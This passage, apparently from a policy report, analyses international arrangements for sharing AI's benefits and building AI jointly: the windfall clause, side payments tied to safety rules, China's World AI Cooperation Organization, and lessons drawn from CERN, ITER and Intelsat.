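But Pardo had already said in 1967 that only a few countries would be able to exploit the seabed, although nobody knew how much the nodules would earn. The same was true of the Moon's resources in 1979, and the leading space powers still stayed out of the Moon Agreement. Uncertainty about a resource's value does not make the states most likely to exploit it willing to share, and uncertainty helps only if each state thinks that another might get the resource instead.

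### Whether states share because poorer countries have leverage

Another explanation is that rich countries share only when poorer countries have something they need. Kenya can refuse access to its microbes, and Indonesia could withhold its flu samples. Non-nuclear states likewise secured a promise of nuclear technology by agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons. Poorer countries had nothing comparable to offer in negotiations over the Moon.

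| Scheme | Were the likely winners known? | Did poorer states hold something the rich needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | No | No | Wide acceptance, with no duty to share income |
| Seabed, 1982 terms | Mostly | Partly, through the rest of the convention | Leading industrial states refused |
| Seabed, 1994 terms | Mostly | Partly | Wide acceptance of weaker duties |
| Moon Agreement | Mostly | No | 17 parties |
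| Nagoya Protocol | Mostly | Yes | About 140 parties |
| High seas treaty | Partly | Partly, through their support for protected areas | More than 80 parties |
| Pandemic Agreement | Mostly | Yes | Adopted but not yet open for signature |

Leverage explains more of these cases than uncertainty does, but it is easy to find some leverage after the fact whenever a treaty succeeds. Leverage can also disappear. The United States, for example, could rely on most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law without accepting the mining rules. A country with a new virus has leverage for perhaps a few weeks, until someone posts the sequence or the virus reaches patients in rich countries. This helps explain why African negotiators want binding contracts before they share anything.

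Cost matters as well. The most widely accepted schemes require small payments, or leave the amount to later negotiation.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

If uncertainty makes states share, it is probably too late to get a general promise to share from the United States and China. They might still accept a duty to share profits so large that neither expects to earn them soon, but they would probably resist it as those profits came closer. Countries without a frontier developer could more easily agree to share among themselves, since none of them knows which will have the next successful company.

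If leverage matters more, each country's share of AI's benefits will depend on what it can withhold. India, with its large market, and Chile, with its minerals, could then expect much better terms than Malawi, even though Malawi needs help more. Training data would give countries little leverage, because developers need no further permission once they have a copy, just like companies that download a genetic sequence.

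The common heritage model would be especially hard to apply to AI because companies already own the leading models and the chips that run them, whereas nobody owned the deep seabed in 1967.

The two explanations also imply different strategies for poorer governments. A government that accepts the uncertainty explanation should press now for a general promise to share, even a vague one, while one that accepts the leverage explanation should avoid selling what it has too cheaply and ask for payments that continue for as long as AI companies use it.

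## Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Benefit-sharing means deliberate arrangements to spread a technology's benefits to other countries. Trade spreads benefits too, but companies sell to people who can pay, so poor countries may get AI later or in a less useful form. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that governments and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the income that AI produces.

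| What a country receives | Who controls it afterwards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data, skills and training methods | Mostly the recipient, though a cloud provider can cut off rented computing power | The recipient builds something dangerous, or lacks the other resources it needs to build anything |
| Access to AI systems | The provider, unless it publishes the model's files | People misuse the system, or come to depend on it |
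| Income | The recipient, once it has the money | The payer stops paying, or officials misspend the money |

### Why countries want to share AI

Some supporters of benefit-sharing want faster economic development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could improve their clinics, schools and farms, though it could also automate the factory and office work that poor countries sell abroad. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values. States that lead in AI often have diplomatic aims, such as winning support for safety rules or gaining customers before a rival does.

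The motives for sharing AI's benefits favour different arrangements. Free online access to an American medical model might help Kenyan patients within weeks, but it would give Kenya no more control over AI than before. A data centre in Nairobi and a few thousand trained engineers would give it more control, but only after several years. If the United States wanted Kenya to enforce safety rules in return, it would prefer to offer online access, because it could withdraw that access if Kenya stopped enforcing them. A Kenyan government that wanted independence would consider this the offer's main drawback.

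### Chips, data and skills

A country that receives chips can largely use them as it likes, but it can use cloud credits only as long as the provider allows. With either, local developers could build models for languages and diseases that American companies neglect.

Each of these resources is much less useful without the others. A university with a thousand chips cannot train a model without engineers, and engineers may emigrate if they cannot get chips. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, so a training programme can end up supplying staff to companies in rich countries. Internet access is also limited, with only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure, which poses little danger and is useful however AI develops.

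A public data trust could license data to developers in return for a percentage of the revenue from any model trained on it. The country that supplied the data would then earn more if the model succeeded, provided the trust could find out which models had used the data.

The chips that would do most for self-determination could also help a government or a criminal group build dangerous systems. A cloud provider could watch for large training runs, and future chips might contain controls that block some uses. Both methods would require the recipient to accept outside monitoring, which would reduce the independence the chips were meant to provide.

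### Access to finished systems

Providing access to an AI model is cheaper than providing the means to develop one, because the model already exists. But access can still be expensive for users. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That was $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest group of countries. OpenAI could charge less there, as streaming companies do, though some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also pay part of the cost. The US Export-Import Bank offers loans for buying American AI, but it approved only about $8 million in such loans between January 2020 and September 2023.

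Some of this help may be unnecessary. Prices have fallen quickly, and by early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Open Chinese models are only around half a year behind the leading models, so a leading state that offers access is providing a somewhat better model than the free ones, plus the computing power to run it. The computing power may be more valuable than the better model to a country with few data centres.

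Providers that offer a model only online can refuse dangerous requests, limit how far customers modify the model, and cut off anyone who abuses it. But they can also cut off a hospital system or a tax office that relies on them. Publishing the model's files would remove that dependence, but nobody could recall the files if the model turned out to be dangerous.

The provider can avoid both problems by publishing the files if the system is narrow, such as one that only identifies crop diseases from photographs, but with a general model that can find flaws in software, the provider has to accept one of them.

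### The windfall clause

Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on AI, vaccines or roads. Leading states could tax AI companies and give more foreign aid, but judging by their aid budgets, they probably would not give much. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

A windfall clause would not depend on legislatures. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed Bostrom's idea into a contract that a company would sign before it had much prospect of enormous profits. The company would promise to donate a rising share of its pre-tax profits, measured against world output so that ordinary economic growth would not trigger large payments. They offer these rates only as an illustration:

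| Profit as a share of world output | Profit if world output is $120 trillion | Share of profit in this range that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The figure of $120 trillion is realistic, since the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at about $118 trillion in 2025 and projects $126 trillion for 2026. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion) plus 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion), a total of about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit.

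Divided equally, the money would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $21 a year. If it went only to the 700 million poorest, each would get about $244. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive the money and who should decide.

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate, and Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output. The clause also depends on one company earning most of the profits. If five companies earned $400 billion each, their combined profit would still be $2 trillion, but each would owe only $2.8 billion. The total would be $14 billion, or less than $2 a person. Basing the rates on the whole industry's profits would avoid this shortfall, but what each company owed would then depend on its competitors' profits.

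#### Why a company might sign

A company might promise to donate part of any very large profits to attract staff and customers, or to make governments less likely to seize those profits. The promise could also seem cheap while the profits were remote. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Earnings at that level would oblige it to donate $488 billion a year. After discounting later payments by 10% a year and weighting them by the 1% chance, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, around 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

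The same promise would cost far more today if large profits now seem closer. With a 20% chance of owing $488 billion a year starting in ten years, the expected cost by the same method is about $340 billion. A higher expected cost also weakens the legal case for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law lets directors sign because courts should judge a donation by its expected cost at the time of signing, but they assumed that cost would be low. They warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall began to look likely.

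#### Whether a company would pay

O'Keefe and colleagues think that a contract covering the whole corporate group would stop a signatory from hiding profits in a subsidiary. A signatory would also gain little by selling its AI to a company that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit. But a company could refuse to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a lawyer's analysis, warns that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract.

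The company's home government may be a bigger obstacle to sharing the windfall than the company itself. US corporation tax, currently 21%, could raise up to $420 billion on a $2 trillion profit, all of it for the US Treasury. If the $171 billion windfall payment were divided equally among everyone in the world, Americans would get about $7 billion. If AI had put many of them out of work, Congress would be under pressure to keep more of the money in the country.

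A government can also refuse a company's offer to share its profits. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from the atomic bomb programme. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

### Sharing as payment for accepting safety rules

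Strategic benefit-sharing offers countries a share of the gains from AI in return for joining an agreement. Chips for Peace, for example, would reward countries for regulating frontier AI. The share has to be worth more than the recipient loses by joining and less than the giver gains from the agreement.

Suppose that a leading state wants a smaller country to adopt its safety rules and stop companies from re-exporting chips. Compliance and lost investment would cost the smaller country $6 billion a year, while lower risk would be worth $1 billion to it, so joining would cost it $5 billion overall. Its membership is worth $12 billion a year to the leading state. Any payment between $5 billion and $12 billion then leaves both better off:

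| Outcome (billions of dollars a year) | Smaller country | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Joins without a payment | −5 | 12 |
| Joins for a payment of 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Joins for a payment of 14 | 9 | −2 |

AI services can be a better side payment than cash. Suppose the leading state gains $12 billion from an agreement and must compensate a smaller country with $8 billion. If it pays in cash, it keeps $4 billion. If it instead provides AI access that is worth $8 billion to the smaller country but costs only $3 billion to provide, it keeps $9 billion. Free models reduce this advantage, because a country will not give up much for AI access if the free models are nearly as good.

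The leading state may not receive the whole benefit of the agreement. If $8 billion of the $12 billion went to other countries, its own gain would be $4 billion, too little to justify a cash payment of $5 billion. Rich countries would then need a common fund, as they had for ozone. A reputation for paying could also encourage governments to start risky AI projects in order to be paid to stop.

Side payments are much less likely to persuade a rival to stop racing. In the windfall example, China's 1.4 billion people would receive about $29 billion, or 1.5% of the winning company's profit. China would probably demand something that increased its power, such as the files of the best models or a vote on how to use them. The United States, worried about relative gains, would be reluctant to agree. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing AI technology could bring a trailing state close enough to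 the leader to make racing worthwhile. Sharing income or new medicines carries less of this risk because it does less to narrow the technological gap.

Rivals can more easily share tools that protect everyone. The United States gives other governments, including China, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. An AI system that spots early signs of an epidemic could be shared in a similar way. A system that finds flaws in software would be harder to share, since an attacker could use it too.

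### When an offer becomes a threat

A leading state can also make the smaller country worse off for refusing. Dennis and colleagues describe how it could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction if the smaller country joins an agreement. If losing access to chips would cost the smaller country $6 billion a year, it will join without payment, because joining costs it only $5 billion. Both governments can call this benefit-sharing, although the smaller country ends up $5 billion a year worse off than before the threat. A fair test of an offer is therefore whether it leaves the recipient better off than it was before any restriction.

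Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to concentrate power further in the United States and China. They compare it to foreign aid, which donors also use to compete for influence, but with fewer alternative donors for recipients to turn to. They also describe four barriers to fairer sharing: governments treat AI as a matter of national security, countries have no common rules on access and intellectual property, companies see little profit in poor countries, and many of those countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use AI well.

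The objection that sharing benefits makes recipients dependent on a leading state probably holds for online access and chips, which that state can withhold later. It is weaker against cash, which a recipient can spend on reducing its dependence. Refusing all help would not make a poor country independent, since it would still have to buy foreign AI or do without.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market. But India would have little reason to use its influence to negotiate for anyone else. A group of countries that negotiated together could do more for its weakest members, as long as the strongest did not accept separate offers.

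Competition between the United States and China also protects smaller countries. If Chinese suppliers could replace two thirds of what the smaller country would lose, being cut off by the United States would cost it only $2 billion, and it could again demand a payment of at least $3 billion to join. An agreement between the two powers to control dangerous AI might end this protection, because neither would replace what the other withheld. Smaller countries therefore have reason to ask for guarantees of access in any such agreement. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7, a group of rich democracies, to establish enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. The United States is a member and controls most of what the guarantees would cover, so they would have little effect without its consent.

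### The Oxford Martin framework

In December 2025 researchers brought together by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed to treat access and safety as parts of one bargain. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) define benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three parts:

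1. Redistribution of economic gains.
2. Technology transfer, with help to build the capacity to use it.
3. Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

The framework also sets out what developing countries need before they can benefit. This is a useful addition to the exchange in the nuclear treaty, which promised technology without addressing whether the recipient could use it.

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative written for the February 2026 AI summit in India, makes more specific proposals. Countries would share datasets, efficient basic models and standard ways of connecting to them, much like India's public payment system, which any bank could join. India's national supercomputers could host the first centre. Owners of important AI techniques could pool their patents, as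 drug companies have done for some medicines. Developing countries would lead a review of how AI helps and harms their people in practice.

Including safety in the definition makes sense, since poor countries are the least protected if something goes wrong. But technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict whenever a useful model is also dangerous. The companion article recommends that governments commit to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, and an open Chinese model has already produced working attacks on a web browser. Small models for farming or translation pose much less risk, so the proposals are most convincing where they focus on those.

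Somebody also has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If only the leading states decide, others may suspect them of protecting their own companies. The proposed review would give developing countries their own evidence, but they would also need a vote on which capabilities to withhold.

### How to keep the winner paying

A promise to share is worth less if the giver can later break it. In the earlier example, suppose the smaller country cannot undo its costs and thinks there is a 40% chance that the leading state will never pay. The promised $8 billion is then worth only $4.8 billion to it, so it will refuse unless the promise rises to at least $8.3 billion. If it thought the chance of default was above 58%, it would need a promise of more than $12 billion, which the leading state would not make.

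#### Equity stakes

A share in a company is harder to withdraw than a pledge to donate, because the company cannot cut one shareholder's dividend without cutting it for everyone who holds the same class of share. If an international fund owned 5% of a company that earned $2 trillion a year and paid out half in dividends, the fund would receive $50 billion a year. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares across the AI supply chain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has studied a trust in which everyone on earth would hold a share.

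OpenAI's history gives some support for preferring shares to promises of distant profits. The company originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, before there were any such profits to share, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. The nonprofit could end up with more or less money than under the cap, depending on how much OpenAI earns.

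A fund would have to buy its shares early, since 5% of a company worth $1 trillion already costs $50 billion. Shares also offer less protection against a government than against a company, because the company's home state could freeze the fund's holdings, as Western governments froze Russian reserves in 2022.

#### Advance payments

The leading state could pay before the recipient acts, but then the recipient might take the money and break the rules. Small instalments limit this danger. If the leading state paid $2 billion at the start of each quarter, it would never risk losing more than one payment, and the recipient could stop complying as soon as a payment failed to arrive.

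Instalments work less well for sacrifices that are hard to reverse. A country that closed its best AI laboratory would lose its researchers within months and might need years to rebuild. It could ask for a much larger first payment, or agree to suspend the laboratory's most dangerous work while keeping its staff. But a leading state can pay in advance only from wealth it already has, and a rival might want a share of far larger future gains.

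#### Staged access

A provider could begin by sharing narrow or older models and offer stronger ones as the recipient showed that it could protect them. The two sides would need to agree on the tests beforehand and let an outside body judge the results. Otherwise, the provider could keep raising the standard.

The provider could also hand over the files of a model about a year old while offering its newest one only online. If it later cut off the online service, the recipient could keep its hospitals and tax offices running on the older model. Handing over the older model would add little danger if open models of similar ability were already available, as they usually have been. The recipient would still need its own chips to run the model, so the arrangement works only if some computing power is shared too.

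All these remedies work only if the giver still has something to lose by breaking its promise, and a country with the only superintelligence may not. Other countries would be better protected if they already had some control over the system, which is one argument for joint ownership.

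## Building technology together: joint institutions and China's co-construction formula

Co-construction means that states jointly design, fund and run a technology or the institution that governs it. Unlike benefit-sharing, it gives participants a say in decisions. If an American company gives Kenyan hospitals free access to its medical model, Kenya receives a benefit. Kenya becomes a participant if its government also votes on what the company builds next and its engineers help build it. It could then object to new terms before the company adopts them, not only afterwards.

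A country's vote gives it little influence if other members can always outvote it or if the host government can ignore the result. An institution can therefore be joint in name while one country controls it.

### China's formula and its translations

Chinese officials often describe the international order they want in three words, *gongshang*, *gongjian* and *gongxiang*, which mean discussing together, building together and sharing together. They have long used the formula for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building railways, ports and power stations abroad, and now apply it to AI.

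English versions of China's formula differ. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) has "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", while Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) has "joint contribution for shared benefit". The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is closest to the Chinese, with "joint consultation, co-construction, and shared benefits".

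The wording of the middle term matters most. A country can contribute land, money or data without helping to design anything, so "joint contribution" is a weaker commitment than "co-construction". A railway that a Chinese company designs and builds with a loan that the host country repays could count as joint contribution, but hardly as co-construction. None of the versions specifies who votes or how much each country pays, so the formula has to be judged by the institutions that use it.

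### The World Internet Conference report

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report. They finished it in November 2025, and it reached a wider research audience a year later. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, and British, German and Brazilian universities. It is expert advice rather than Chinese policy, although its criticism of export controls matches Beijing's.

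The report recommends a system centred on the United Nations and compares each mechanism with an existing one. These are the main proposals:

| Purpose | Proposed mechanism | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting danger early | Shared monitoring of frontier models and reports of misuse | Nuclear accident notification |
| Making tests comparable | Common standards and recognition of one another's test results | Aviation and shipping standards |
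| Responding to an emergency | Joint action to suspend research, halt a model's use or freeze money | The World Health Organization's emergency committees |
| Helping poorer countries | Development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet targets | The Global Environment Facility |
| Keeping promises | Regular reviews and arbitration | The World Trade Organization |

Emergency action is the most ambitious of these, and the report does not settle who could order it. It suggests a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, which might gain oversight powers through later treaties. The Assembly cannot order a country to stop a training run, so the platform could do so only if the United States and China had accepted such a treaty. The report also proposes linking each country's international reputation to its compliance record. That might influence a government that needs goodwill,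 but it is unlikely to sway one that expects superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage.

Proposed international rules on computing power, data, algorithms and chips would affect the United States most, because it could no longer decide alone who may buy the best chips. It would probably reject them. China would have less to lose, at least until its own chips were good enough to be worth restricting.

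The report mostly proposes that countries jointly build test platforms, datasets, training programmes and computing centres in developing countries. It does not propose a joint laboratory for frontier models. This is less than "co-construction" suggests, but more achievable, because rivals can share test methods without giving away their models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the organisation had 38 founding members by November, and that China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature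 voted on 6 November.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists WAICO's first 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran belong, as do Kenya and South Africa, which also signed the Norway-Finland call. The United States, India, Japan and all European Union countries are absent. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population, but their populations add up to about 40%.

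Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, align technical standards, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. None of these functions would let it inspect a laboratory or limit a training run. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave by giving at least a year's notice.

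A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend, or at least 26 of the 38, so as few as 18 could adopt a decision. China has no veto, so the other members could outvote it.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting, and Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. Wider ratification would remove this problem, but some signatories may wait to see what membership brings.

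Members are to pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten classes and has a further class for the poorest. The Council can adjust a country's payments for its level of development. It may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided this does not distort the organisation's purposes, and the organisation can earn income from its projects. The members have not yet agreed on the detailed financial rules. These will matter because if China and its companies paid for most of the programmes, other members would hesitate to vote against them.

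### Wider participation and Chinese influence

The argument that the organisation widens participation starts from how few countries have taken part in AI governance. The World Internet Conference report cites a UN finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major initiatives. António Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries). Lesotho and Togo have a vote in the organisation but not in the G20. *China's WAICO Initiative*, from the Turkish research centre ANKASAM, argues that the organisation could become a truly multilateral platform as more countries join.

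*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, presents more sceptical expert views. Michael Caster, of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, expects China to use the organisation to make state control of information seem normal. He thinks it could succeed without replacing any existing body, because members would carry Chinese ideas into more influential ones. Veronika Blablová thinks the organisation has so far mostly brought together work that China already does with individual countries. In her view, it could give China reliable supporters at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI, and Chinese standards might then spread through the software rather than through documents.

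Both accounts can be right, because a government may gain influence by providing something other countries want. The help announced so far is modest. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a university centre in Beijing, highlights 5,000 training places for developing countries, or about 135 each if only the 37 members other than China shared them. Blablová also points out that Chinese models have been easier to misuse than comparable Western ones, so the organisation could help both China's reputation and its customers by encouraging better safety tests.

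The organisation's future behaviour will be better evidence of its independence from China than its founding text. If Zambia asked for a farming model and was offered Brazilian and European systems as well as Chinese ones, the matching service would widen Zambia's choice, but it would be closer to an export agency if nearly every match led to a Chinese supplier. A Council vote against a Chinese proposal would be even stronger evidence of independence than a varied set of matches.

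Even an independent Council would control only the organisation's own programmes. Alibaba and DeepSeek would still decide what models to build, and the Chinese government would still regulate them. The organisation therefore offers consultation and some benefit-sharing, but not yet co-construction of frontier AI.

### What CERN, ITER and Intelsat shared

Governments have built expensive technology together before. Examples include CERN, a European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental reactor in France meant to produce energy by fusing atoms. Another is Intelsat, which ran a worldwide network of communications satellites from the 1960s until its members privatised it in 2001.

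| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members, roughly by national income | The European Union about 45%, six others about 9% each | Members, by their use of the satellites |
| Votes | One per country | Weighted, with unanimity on many issues | By investment, with limits on the largest investor |
| Intellectual property | Results are public | Every member can use the results | Members could use inventions made under its contracts |
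| Security | No military work | Peaceful uses only | A civilian network, separate from American military satellites |
| Exit | After about a year's notice | Not in the first ten years, and never for the host | On short notice, with a settlement of the member's investment |

CERN gives its members the most equal control. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote in the council, the same as Bulgaria. The twelve European governments that founded CERN in 1954 could accept this because no country gains a military or commercial lead when physicists discover a particle. CERN can publish its results for the same reason. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, into the public domain.

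A "CERN for AI" is a popular proposal, but a frontier AI laboratory could not safely copy CERN's openness if that meant publishing the files of dangerous models. A member's withdrawal would also be harder to manage. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983 without making anyone less safe, but a country that left a joint AI laboratory might take a copy of the laboratory's best model.

### ITER's cost shares and delays

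ITER's seven members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The Union pays about 45.5% of the cost of building the reactor and each of the others about 9%, but all of them can use all the results. China therefore gets the same knowledge as the Union for about a fifth of what the Union pays. The Union accepted this partly because it wanted the reactor, and the jobs and contracts that came with it, in Europe.

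Voting is also weighted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* puts the Union's share of votes at 45% and each other member's at 10%. Many decisions require unanimity, so the Union cannot run the project as it likes.

Members provide most of their share as components rather than money, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make the important parts. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, and South Korea and Europe made sections of the same vacuum vessel. This spread the knowledge, but one late or faulty part could delay everyone. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some vessel sections did not match closely enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had cracked.

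When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the machine on in 2016 at a cost of about €5 billion. Under a 2024 plan, research would begin in 2034 and the machine would start using its full fusion fuel in 2039. The cost has grown to more than €20 billion. This is partly because of joint management, since a single company could have chosen one supplier for each part and moved its budget when something went wrong. Nobody had built such a machine before, and the pandemic also closed factories. Members can also delay the project without leaving it. In 2008 the US Congress cut that year's American contribution from a planned $160 million to about $11 million.

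A joint AI developer could not survive delays of that kind. If its members took a year to agree on how to divide the work, anyone could by then download an open model better than the one they had planned. Members would need to contribute money rather than components, and managers would need to be able to spend it without each government's approval.

Russia and the Western members of ITER kept working together on the reactor after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. ITER's members continued partly because the reactor needs Russian parts, and probably also because fusion power, unlike AI, is still too distant to affect the balance of power.

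### How the United States shared control of Intelsat

In 1964 the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose to work through an international organisation. Forethought attributes this choice to the publicity benefits, for which the United States was willing to give up some control. The United States also wanted partners for a practical reason, because a satellite telephone call to France requires a ground station there.

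Members' shares depended on forecasts of how much they would use the network. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with 61%. Western European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the other 8.5%. Up to 17% could go to countries that joined later, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its share. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (83% of 61%), still a majority.

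Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, initially 73.5% in all. The Western Europeans could block a decision if they all voted together, but nobody could adopt one without Comsat, which also managed the network. The arrangement was unequal but fast, and Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit eight months after the agreement.

The founders had called the arrangement temporary and promised to renegotiate it. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, shares followed actual use and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A decision could also pass if all but three of the board's members supported it, whatever their shares, so the United States could no longer block a decision alone. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

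This is a rare case of a leading country gradually giving up control of an important technology by agreement. In the meantime, the United States protected its position by restricting exports of satellite technology that might help other countries build competing networks. It would also launch a French-German satellite only if the owners did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival network in 1971.

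Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger. The United States could give up its majority in Intelsat over nine years because nothing Intelsat did in the meantime would let the United States dominate the other members. A joint superintelligence project, however, might build superintelligence before the leader's share was reduced as promised. The other members would then face the same commitment problem as a country that had accepted a promise of future income.

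### A joint developer for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together. Middle powers are states with significant diplomatic or industrial influence that do not lead in frontier AI. Their governments would control the developer, so they would have a system that neither the United States nor China could switch off.

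They could afford it. Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea together produce about $20 trillion a year. Half a percent of that is $100 billion, more than fifty times CERN's annual budget. Getting enough computing power would be harder, because the two leaders have most of the world's supply and American export rules apply to the best new chips. The middle powers have some leverage, since nobody can make those chips without machines from Dutch and Japanese companies.

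The two leaders would not join, because the project is meant to reduce dependence on them. The project could make a race more dangerous by adding a competitor. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, with no information and the greatest enmity, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. But if three middle powers would otherwise run separate projects, a joint project would cut the number of teams from five to three and lower the chance from 80% to 67%. The model gives every team the same prospects, so it exaggerates the effect of a project that is far behind.

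A joint project that never caught up with the leaders could still be useful. It would give its members engineers who understand frontier systems well enough to check other countries' claims, and a fallback if a leader threatened to withdraw access. To serve as a fallback, its models would need to be only somewhat better than the free ones. Members should be clear about whether they are paying for this or for an attempt to overtake the leaders, which would cost much more and create more danger.

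### A joint laboratory under a framework convention

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* in 2024. Governments would first sign a general treaty and then add protocols on particular subjects, as they did for ozone and climate. Such a convention could create institutions including a joint laboratory.

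This approach lets governments start before they agree on the hardest questions, but it postpones the question of control. If every country had one vote, the United States and China would be giving their most valuable technology to a majority they could not control. If votes were allocated by computing power, the United States could have more than 70% of them. The timetable is also uncertain, since the first ozone protocol came two years after its framework treaty, but the first climate protocol took five.

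A leading country would take part in a joint project if it was unsure of winning alone. Suppose that winning alone is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth −100 and a share in a joint project is worth 50. If its chance of winning is *w*, racing is worth 200*w* − 100 on average, so the country should prefer the joint project whenever *w* is below 75%. If the joint project also lowers the chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000 by three percentage points, it is worth another 30 and the threshold rises to 90%.

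| A country's chance of winning alone | Value of racing | Value of joining | Value of joining if it also reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −40 | 50 | 80 |
| 70% | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 80% | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| 95% | 90 | 50 | 80 |

By this reasoning, the best time to negotiate is while neither country is confident of winning. The country that is behind gains more from joining, so the leader could ask for a larger share. But each government must also believe that the other is not continuing its own work in secret, and officials may overestimate their own country's chances, as Groves did in 1946.

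A joint laboratory would slow a race only if countries stopped their national projects. The laboratory would then be a form of international monopoly and would require inspectors. If the national projects continued, the laboratory could still spread safety methods, but each country would have reason to keep its best engineers and ideas at home.

### An AI project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed an international project, modelled on Intelsat, to build advanced AI. The United States would lead a group of allied countries and have the most influence, while the others would invest, vote and share in the returns.

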